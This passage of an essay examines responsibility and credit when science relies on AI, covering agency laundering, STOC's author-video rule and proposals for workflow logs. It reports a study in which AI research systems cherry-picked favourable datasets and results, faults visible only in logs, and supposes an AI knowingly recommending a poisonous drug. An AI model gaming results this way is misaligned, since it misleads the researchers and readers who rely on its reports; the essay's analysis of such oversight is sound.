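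People also have an interest in making the gap look larger than it is. Mizrahi uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term "agency laundering" for avoiding responsibility by blaming an AI system when things go wrong. A Canadian tribunal ruled on a clear example in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

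Users can be responsible too. In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, argued that people can deserve full blame for bad text they produce with a language model but only weak praise for good text. Praise depends on skill and effort, which the model may have made unnecessary, while carelessness is enough for blame. The American lawyers who relied on cases invented by ChatGPT were fined 5,000 dollars, but nobody would have admired them for finding the cases if they had been real.

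Authors who use AI may get less credit for a good result while remaining just as responsible for errors. Ordinary work has similar asymmetries, though they may seem unfair. For example, a night watchman is blamed for leaving a door open but not praised for locking it. A more practical problem is that the asymmetry gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, since readers will admire Ana more if they think she wrote a good paper alone. Authors who follow disclosure rules therefore give up some praise without reducing their responsibility.

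Brian Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues later studied public opinion among 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a useful text if the model had been trained further on the user's own earlier writing. This training made little difference to how much they blamed users for a harmful text, with a partial exception in China. People therefore seem to base credit, but not blame, on how much the result draws on the user's own work.

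Full blame is fair only if the user had a real chance to catch the mistake. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a doctor who reviews an AI system's assessments as the system greatly increases her caseload. Her formal responsibility stays the same, but she has less time to exercise it. An AI agent can also carry out a series of steps before anyone sees the result, by which time it may be too late to intervene. A hospital that gives one doctor 200 scans a day to approve and blames her for the tumour she misses is also laundering its agency, by shifting responsibility onto a person instead of a machine.

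### Whether a correct result is enough

If people can rely on a machine's results, someone may ask why anyone needs to answer for them. Hullman (2026), a computer scientist at Northwestern University, addresses this question in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*. She defines accountability as being answerable for a claim, which means being able to describe what it rests on and respond when someone challenges it.

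Hullman thinks people who defend human understanding usually lose the argument because they let understanding look like a pleasant mental state that science could do without. She thinks the important question is what happens when something goes wrong. In the version she discusses, Tao's cancer treatment has a certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but the AI might have found a weakness in the trial. A paper whose authors cannot explain it is similarly risky because readers have nobody to ask if its claims fail. Hullman sees criticism and accountability as part of how science produces knowledge, so she thinks people who treat them as an inconvenience mistake verified results for knowledge.

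She traces the opposite attitude to the "value-free ideal", which shaped ideas about science in the decades after the Second World War. According to this ideal, scientists should judge a claim only by evidence and truth, not by ethical or social values. Anyone who believes this will find it natural to say that it doesn't matter who makes a claim as long as it is correct.

Her opponents reply that a correct result is enough. They argue that a patient with advanced cancer would take Tao's treatment without asking who could explain it, and that if machines have solved verification, insisting on an author who can answer for the result is gatekeeping or nostalgia.

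This reply is weak because people only ever have evidence of correctness, such as the patient's certificate and trial result. Even in mathematics, that evidence can fall short of correctness, as the Yang–Mills proof shows. Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a little too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Lean accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of a slightly different claim. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. Someone who thought verification had settled the matter would have had no reason to check whether the theorem was the right one.

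But Hullman's argument does not show that a result must have someone to answer for it to count as knowledge. Euclid has been dead for more than two thousand years, and people still know his theorems because many others can explain the grounds for them. So someone other than the author can answer for a result. A person can also know something without being able to answer for it. Most people could not give grounds for their belief that the Earth orbits the Sun, beyond having learned it at school.

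Accountability seems more important to keeping knowledge than to having it. If Leo's belief about ibuprofen is true and well founded, he knows it today. But if pharmacologists later find that the warning was exaggerated, someone has to notice, work out which other advice depends on it, and correct that too. A science in which nobody could do this might contain a lot of knowledge at first, but errors would build up and nobody could tell which results to keep. This is a strong reason to require someone to answer for every result, even the correct ones, because nobody knows in advance which results are correct.

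### A video and a log

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made this demand a rule for its 2027 meeting. Authors must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides and edit the recording, but a listed author must give the talk on camera. If the authors miss the video deadline, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires every author to be human and limits each person to five submissions.

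STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the organisers' reasons. They say that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and that people who do so cannot give a useful talk or answer basic questions about their own papers. They also worried about a surge in submissions, expecting between 1,200 and 1,600 after receiving about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list shows 1,665. At 20 minutes each, the videos would total 555 hours.

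Reviewers do not have to watch the recorded talks, but they may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor. This policy could exclude a true and important result that Lean has checked, but it is still reasonable, because a conference exists partly so that people can learn from each other, and rejecting a paper does not imply that its theorem is unknown. The video tests whether an author can answer for the work. It shows little about who deserves the credit, since a good teacher can explain a proof found by another person or a machine. A recorded talk is also easier to rehearse than a conversation, in which someone might ask what would go wrong if an assumption were dropped.

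Mo's proposal, published at a machine learning conference in July 2026, relies on records more than on explanations. She points out that scientists accept each other's incomplete explanations partly because a colleague has a reputation to lose, risks punishment for misconduct and can answer further questions. An AI agent has no reputation or career, and its answers may not reflect how it reached its result. Mo therefore calls observable workflows "the technical substitute for social accountability". Software would automatically record each prompt, output and decision, and link every conclusion to its supporting data. If any of the data later changed, the software would flag everything that depended on them.

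There is some evidence that such records help. Mo cites a study in which Luo and colleagues found that two AI research systems picked favourable datasets and selected their best results after the fact. Readers could easily miss these faults in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to find them.

People can use a log to find out some of what they would otherwise ask a colleague, such as which experiments failed. A log also makes cheating and carelessness easier to detect, but it cannot replace the fear of being caught, because detection improves behaviour only if a person suffers the consequences. Mo accepts this in practice, since she says that humans must remain accountable for what AI contributes. "Substitute" is therefore too strong a word for her proposal. Logs are also far too long to read when an agent tries 10,000 configurations in a night, so she suggests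 automatic checks for everything, human checks of a random sample, and full review only for important claims.

Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend a much shorter record. Researchers who decide to rely on an AI contribution should write down the claim, what they will use it for, what they checked, what remains unsettled and why they accepted it. For important decisions, they should add the reviewer's name and the date. Someone who finds a mistake ten years later would then know whom to ask, or at least what that person had and had not checked. A full log could help locate the faulty step, but it might not show who decided the result was good enough.

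### If the machine did know

Beisbart describes AI as a tool that extends what people can know, but doesn't rule out that it could become a knower itself. Some of these conclusions would change if it did.

Credit for discovery would change most. If Claude knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true and knew why its argument worked, then Mowshowitz's headline would be literally right, and Claude would share the credit as a mathematician does. If Claude knows nothing, its contribution is more like that of a powerful instrument, and the credit has to go to Alpöge, to the people who built Claude, or to nobody. There would be an achievement gap only in the second case, since in the first Claude would be the achiever. But Danaher and Nyholm's worry about people would remain in both cases, because a mathematician who wanted to find the proof achieves nothing herself by learning that a machine found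 it.

The rule against AI authors would not change, because it is based on responsibility rather than knowledge. A child of five can know who broke the vase, but she could not take responsibility for a scientific paper. A company can be responsible for a fault that none of its employees knew about. Journals would have reason to change the rule if an AI system could bear the consequences of being wrong, for example by paying compensation or losing a position that it valued. *The Decision No One Authored* makes the related argument that someone must exercise answerable judgement over a decision, whether or not the machine is conscious and whether or not it is right. It allows that a sufficiently capable future system might supply that judgement.

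If a machine could form a complete idea of an invention and know that it would work, the American requirement of conception would be harder to defend in principle. Patent law would still stay the same until legislators changed it, because the courts based their decisions on the wording of statutes.

Knowledge would also matter to blame. Suppose the laboratory's AI recommended one of its molecules for patients, knowing it was poisonous. That would be much worse than an innocent mistake, and if the system could also understand why poisoning people is wrong, it might deserve blame. Ben would still have to explain why he gave it that power and what he did to check its recommendations, just as employers remain responsible when an employee knowingly does harm at work.
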